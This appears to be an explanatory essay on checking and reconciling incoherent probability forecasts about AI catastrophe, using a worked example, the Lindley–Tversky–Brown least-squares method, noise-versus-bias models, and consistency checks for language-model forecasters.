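These answers contradict each other, though none looks odd by itself. By the rule of total probability, P(U) should be 25% of 30% plus 75% of 8%, which is 13.5%, but she said 10%. For C, the rule gives 10% of 50% plus 90% of 20%, or 23%, which is close to her 25%. P(C) and P(U | C) give a 7.5% probability that both events happen, but P(U) and P(C | U) give 5%.

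Changing P(U) to 13.5% would remove the first contradiction and shrink the other two. The calculated P(C) would rise to 24%, and the two figures for the probability of both events would be 7.5% and 6.8%. Her p(doom) is therefore the answer that fits worst, perhaps because she settled on 10% long ago and has repeated it without recalculating it.

The likelihood ratio for C depends on which answers we use.

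| Calculation | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Odds at 30% divided by odds at 10% | 3.9 |
| Odds at 30% divided by odds at 11.6% (the average of 10% and 13.5% in log odds) | 3.3 |
| Odds at 30% divided by odds at 13.5% | 2.7 |
| 50% divided by 20% | 2.5 |

Hanna also answers two tradeoff questions about a precaution. She first says the highest risk she would accept without it is 5%, which implies that ignoring a real danger would be 19 times as bad as taking a needless precaution. Later she says it would be 100 times as bad, which implies an action threshold of about 1%. These ratios differ about fivefold, but the risk estimates of 10% and 13.5% are above both thresholds, so she should support the precaution whichever answers we believe.

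Hanna's next decision is less secure. If the deadline for C passes and C hasn't happened, her stated probability of U is 8%, still above the 5% threshold for keeping the precaution. But an interviewer who hadn't asked for that probability would have calculated it from her P(U), P(C) and P(U | C) and got 3.3%, which would mean dropping the precaution.

### The checks in the 2023 study

Some sets of three answers are impossible. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 1% for U, 30% for C, and 5% for U given C. The probability of both U and C is then 30% × 5% = 1.5%, which is more than the 1% given for U, so P(U | not-C) would have to be −0.7%.

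When Rosenberg and colleagues calculated P(U | not-C) in their 2023 study, they looked for impossible sets of answers and asked participants to revise them. They discarded six of the 647 sets because the participant declined or the revised answers were still impossible, and seven more because P(U | not-C) came out at exactly 0% or 100%, which they considered a mistake. The thirteen sets made up 2% of the total, which they thought was consistent with competent people making a few honest errors.

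This test is weak, because someone who picked all three numbers at random would produce a possible set half the time, and Hanna's first three answers pass easily. The 2% also leaves out any sets that participants corrected when asked. Four of the thirteen discarded sets were about whether superforecasters would change their minds, which was the most informative crux for the sceptics of those resolving by 2030. The group was so small that losing those answers could have affected this crux's ranking.

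Calculating the fourth answer instead of asking for it can also make a crux look more informative than it is. Hanna's first three answers imply that P(U | not-C) is 3.3%, which makes the crux worth 19% as much to her as an oracle. If we instead use her stated 8% and accept the 13.5% it implies for P(U), the crux is worth only 9% as much. A researcher would rank the crux very differently depending on which figure they used, and can't tell from three questions which is right.

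We can also check participants' numbers against their written explanations. A sceptic whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Kim said that a positive finding from METR's evaluations would raise the probability of catastrophe from 0.02% to 5%, a 250-fold increase. Kim's explanation described the increase as "~100x", which would raise the probability to only 2%. Kim was probably thinking in rough orders of magnitude, so we should treat the likelihood ratio as equally rough.

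Another sceptic multiplied the probabilities of the steps leading to a catastrophe and got about a hundredth of their own direct forecast. A gap this large can easily arise, since underestimating the probability of each of five steps by a factor of 2.5 is enough. But the two figures conflict only if every catastrophe must include all the steps. If the product covers one route to catastrophe and the direct forecast covers all of them, the direct forecast should be higher. An interviewer can check whether other routes explain the gap by asking, "How probable is a catastrophe that skips at least one of these steps?"

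### How noise affects a likelihood ratio

Suppose each of Hanna's answers contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log odds. If she really believes 10%, about two-thirds of her answers will be between 6% and 16%, a spread that most people would consider quite consistent.

The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the difference between two log odds, so it contains the errors in both. Its standard deviation is 0.5 × √2, or 0.71. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations, or 1.39, either side, which means multiplying or dividing the ratio itself by four. Hanna's ratio of 3.9 is therefore compatible with anything from about 1 to 15. If the ratio is 1, C should not change her probability, and if it is 15, C should raise it from 10% to 63%.

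Her other pair of answers is more reliable, because an error in log odds changes a large probability by a smaller proportion than a small one. Doubling the odds raises a 50% probability by a third, to 67%, but almost doubles a 1% probability. With the same noise, the ratio of P(C | U) to P(C | not-U) is uncertain by a factor of about 2.5 either way. If C were very unlikely whether or not U was true, this pair would be no more reliable than the first.

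People remember their earlier answers, so asking the same question repeatedly doesn't produce independent answers. If it did, asking each of the first two questions a dozen times and averaging the answers would reduce the uncertainty from a factor of four to a factor of about 1.5. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, give this memory of earlier answers as the main reason why measuring a belief is harder than measuring a length. They suggest asking different questions whose answers must be consistent with each other.

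### Finding the nearest coherent answers

Lindley and colleagues assume that a person has a coherent set of beliefs but reports them with errors. They adjust the reported probabilities until they are coherent, as a surveyor adjusts the measured sides and angles of a field until they fit the laws of geometry. Their best estimate is the coherent set that requires the smallest sum of squared adjustments.

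In Hanna's case, the direct answer for P(U) is 10% and the indirect one is 13.5%. If all her answers have equally large errors in percentage points, the adjusted figure is approximately

10% + (13.5% − 10%) / (1 + v)

where v is the variance of the indirect answer divided by that of the direct one. It equals P(C)² + P(not-C)² + (P(U | C) − P(U | not-C))², or 0.67. The adjusted P(U) is therefore 12.1%. It is closer to 13.5% than to 10% because the indirect answer averages two conditional probabilities, whose errors partly cancel.

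Assuming equal errors in percentage points is implausible for small probabilities, because a person who says 0.1% can't be five points too high. Lindley and colleagues therefore also use log odds. Applying the log-odds version to all six of Hanna's answers gives the following set.

| | Stated | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| P(U) | 10% | 12.1% |
| P(C) | 25% | 23.3% |
| P(U) if C happens | 30% | 26.9% |
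| P(U) if C doesn't happen | 8% | 7.7% |
| P(C) if U is true | 50% | 51.6% |
| P(C) if U is false | 20% | 19.4% |

The likelihood ratio for C is now 2.7 whichever answers we use to calculate it. If the noise in each answer is 0.5 and the errors are independent, this ratio is uncertain by a factor of about 1.8 either way, compared with a factor of four when we use only P(U) and P(U | C). Asking the extra questions therefore gives some of the benefit of repeating the first two.

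The size of the adjustments also gives an estimate of the noise. Hanna's answers imply a standard deviation of about 0.17, well below the assumed 0.5. But this estimate is based on only three surplus answers, so the real figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6.

The forecaster's errors are unlikely to be independent. If she was in a gloomy mood, or had just read an alarming article, all her answers about U may be too high. Lindley and colleagues calculate the effect in an example about the probability of an energy crisis. With independent errors, adding the conditional questions tripled the precision of the estimate (one divided by its variance). When the errors had a correlation of 0.5, precision rose by only 50%, while the estimate stayed at 67%. An analyst who ignores correlation will therefore often get about the right probability but be too confident in it.

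The method can also account for how sure a person is of each answer. The statistician Leonard Savage complained that probability theory can reveal an inconsistency but provides no way to remove it, even though people readily give up an unsure opinion to save a sure one. Lindley and colleagues asked someone for the probabilities of dying from cancer, heart disease, a stroke, another natural cause or an unnatural one. The answers added up to 83% instead of 100%, which the researchers thought might be because the subject was unpleasant. They then asked for a range around each answer and adjusted the answers with wide ranges the most. If Hanna gave narrow ranges for her conditional answers and a wide one for her 10%, P(U) would move further towards 13.5%.

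A simpler approach is to show Hanna the contradiction and ask her to resolve it. Lindley and colleagues accept that this will often work, but argue that a formal model makes clear what information the choice depends on. Hanna could also protect her published p(doom) by changing her other answers to fit it. An interviewer can combine the two approaches by first calculating the adjusted answers and then asking Hanna whether they reflect her view.

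Either way, the result is an estimate of what Hanna believes, not of what someone else should believe after hearing her. Lindley and colleagues illustrate the difference with a person who gives an event 60% and its opposite 30%. The person's adjusted belief is 65%, but an observer who started at 50% and considered the person a good forecaster would move to 77%, because such answers are more likely when the event is going to happen. Nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction, so an observer has little basis for updating on Hanna's answers in this way.

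### Noise or bias

Adjusting and averaging a forecaster's answers helps if the incoherence comes from random errors. If it comes from a bias that affects every answer, the average will be precise but still wrong. Psychologists disagree about how much of people's incoherence comes from random errors.

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts propose that people judge probabilities by the correct rules, but from a noisy memory. In their model, a person counts how many remembered cases had the feature in question, and misreads each case with some small probability d. The average answer for an event with probability p is then

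d + (1 − 2d) × p

If d, the chance of misreading a remembered case, is 5%, someone whose memory contains the event in 10% of cases will say 14% on average. A sceptic whose memory contains it in 0.1% of cases would say about 5% on average. Random misreading therefore systematically pulls average answers towards 50%, and asking again doesn't remove this bias.

The pull from noise cancels out in some checks. For any two events U and C, the probabilities of U and of C should add up to the probability that both happen plus the probability that at least one does. Each side is the sum of two answers, so the pull raises both by the same amount. If people's answers pass this check on average but fail others, noise is a plausible explanation for the failures.

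Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater propose instead that people imagine a few possible outcomes and count how many contain the event. Because so few outcomes are poor evidence, people sensibly move their answer towards 50%. For instance, a person who imagined five futures without a catastrophe might say one in seven instead of zero. The average answers again follow a straight line that is too flat, so many experiments can't distinguish this account from Costello and Watts's.

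The two accounts have different implications for an interviewer. Suppose a forecaster imagines a catastrophe in 1% of futures on average, and adds one future with a catastrophe and one without before calculating the proportion. If they imagine five futures each time, their average answer is 15%, however often the interviewer repeats the question. If they imagine fifty futures before answering once, the average is 2.9%. On this account, an interviewer should give people more time instead of averaging quick answers. If the errors come from misreading memories, more time won't help unless it makes people misread less often.

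A third explanation is unpacking, in which more detailed descriptions inflate the answers. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* describes an experiment in which fifty British analysts read statistics about four fictional tribes and judged how probable it was that a certain man belonged to each. The four answers should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 154% among analysts who used their own methods and 177% among those trained in a standard intelligence technique for comparing hypotheses. Yet when the same people gave the probabilities that the man was friendly and that he was hostile, the totals were 98% and 95%, respectively.

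Both noise and unpacking predict this pattern. In Costello and Watts's model, two opposite answers add up to 100% on average, and four add up to 100% plus 2d, where d is the share of cases people misread. A total of 154% would require people to misread 27% of cases, and 177% would require 39%. Those rates seem too high for noise to explain, so unpacking is probably the larger cause here, although the analysts were combining twelve statistics rather than recalling cases from memory.

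Unpacking is harder to correct in forecasts of AI risk. If a vivid crux makes Hanna's P(U | C) too high, the least-squares method treats the excess as random error and spreads it across her other answers. Her P(U) rises from 10% to 12.1%, even if 10% was the only answer she had thought through.

### Whether coherent answers are more accurate

The analysts' answers improved when the researchers adjusted them to add up to 100%. Their average error fell from 23 percentage points to 15, and also averaging across analysts brought the total reduction to 61%. Much of the improvement from the adjustment is mechanical, however. The same adjustment reduced the average error of randomly generated answers by about the same proportion, from 33 points to 21.

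Adjusting answers to satisfy rules such as "these must add up to 100%" is guaranteed to reduce the total squared error of the set, but it can increase the error of an individual answer. Suppose someone gives U 10% and not-U 80%, and the adjustment changes these to 15% and 85%. If U turns out to be false, the total squared error falls from 0.050 to 0.045, but the error for U rises from 0.010 to 0.0225. An interviewer who cares only about P(U) could therefore make that estimate less accurate by correcting the set.

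Researchers also use incoherence to decide whose answers to trust. In *coherence weighting*, people whose answers need less adjustment to become coherent count for more in the group average. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* reports that adjusting and weighting forecasts improved on a simple average by up to 30%. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues reanalysed data from that research to separate the effects of weighting and adjustment. The data came from 58 students who judged sets of related statements on 60 topics, such as whether Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, whether Buzz Aldrin was, and whether one of the two was. Weighting the adjusted answers by coherence reduced the average error by up to 21.4%.

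It worked better when other topics separated the related statements than when students judged them one after another. Collins and colleagues suggest that anyone can be consistent while the previous answer is fresh in their mind, but that otherwise the people who stay consistent tend to be those who know the facts. An interviewer could therefore learn more from Hanna's contradictions by asking for P(C | U) an hour after P(U | C), with other questions in between.

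These results have limited use for AI risk. Weighting does nothing for a single forecaster, since there are no other forecasters to weigh them against. A student's coherence on 59 topics also didn't predict their accuracy on the 60th well, so a researcher can't identify reliable forecasters of AI risk by testing their coherence on something else. Someone who knows nothing about U or C can also pass all of Hanna's checks by answering 50% to every question about them.

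In a second dataset, 2,858 people reasoned about the genes of fictional turtles, and the correct answers followed from Bayes' rule. People who applied the rule properly were both coherent and accurate, so weighting helped for a different reason than in the first dataset. But with the most extreme weights, accuracy got slightly worse as groups grew from 25 people to 100. Forecasting AI catastrophe does not closely resemble either task, because experts have no known facts to remember and no supplied statistics to combine.

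Training can make people's probability judgments more coherent. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, gave 43 analysts similar problems before and after brief instruction in how to represent and combine information. Their later answers came closer to adding up correctly and to following Bayes' rule. Similar instruction might help Hanna, but an interviewer who wants to use her contradictions to detect errors should record one set of answers before the instruction.

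### Asking language models without memory

A language model can answer the same question many times with no memory of its earlier answers, so researchers can measure the noise in its answers directly. If each answer had an independent error of 0.5 in log odds, averaging a hundred answers each for P(U) and P(U | C) would reduce the uncertainty in the likelihood ratio from a factor of four to about 1.15. Any bias from the model's training or the wording of the question would remain.

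In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on ten rules of probability, including the total-probability rule that exposed Hanna's 13.5%. A program took questions from forecasting platforms and news articles, generated logically related ones, and asked the model each question separately. Most of the models answered 5,000 sets of questions.

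To compare violations of different rules, the researchers treated a model's probabilities as prices for bets and calculated the profit a trader could make whatever happened. This is zero for a coherent forecaster. If Hanna's 10% and 13.5% were two answers to the same question, the trader's profit would be 0.003 on the researchers' scale, and the price that guaranteed it would be 11.6%, the average in log odds. The researchers count a set of answers as a failure only if the profit is at least 0.01, so this pair would pass. Answers of 0.1% and 3.6% are just as far apart in percentage points, but the profit would be 0.025, a clear failure. The measure is therefore stricter for sceptics, whose small probabilities can look almost the same but differ greatly in proportion.

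The more consistent models were also more accurate on questions whose outcomes were known. For some checks, including one on conditional probabilities, the correlation across models was above 0.9, while other checks correlated only weakly with accuracy. Paleka and colleagues suggest that consistency could be an early measure of forecasting skill on questions that won't resolve for years, and have published 3,000 checks on events due to resolve by 2028. The evidence so far comes from 2024 models and questions that resolved within months. A stronger model may be better at both logic and forecasting, so the correlation doesn't show that improving a model's consistency would make it more accurate.

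They tested this too, with a program that asks a model several related questions and adjusts its answer to reduce the contradictions, much as the least-squares method adjusts Hanna's. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks the program used, but they were no more consistent on other checks and no more accurate.
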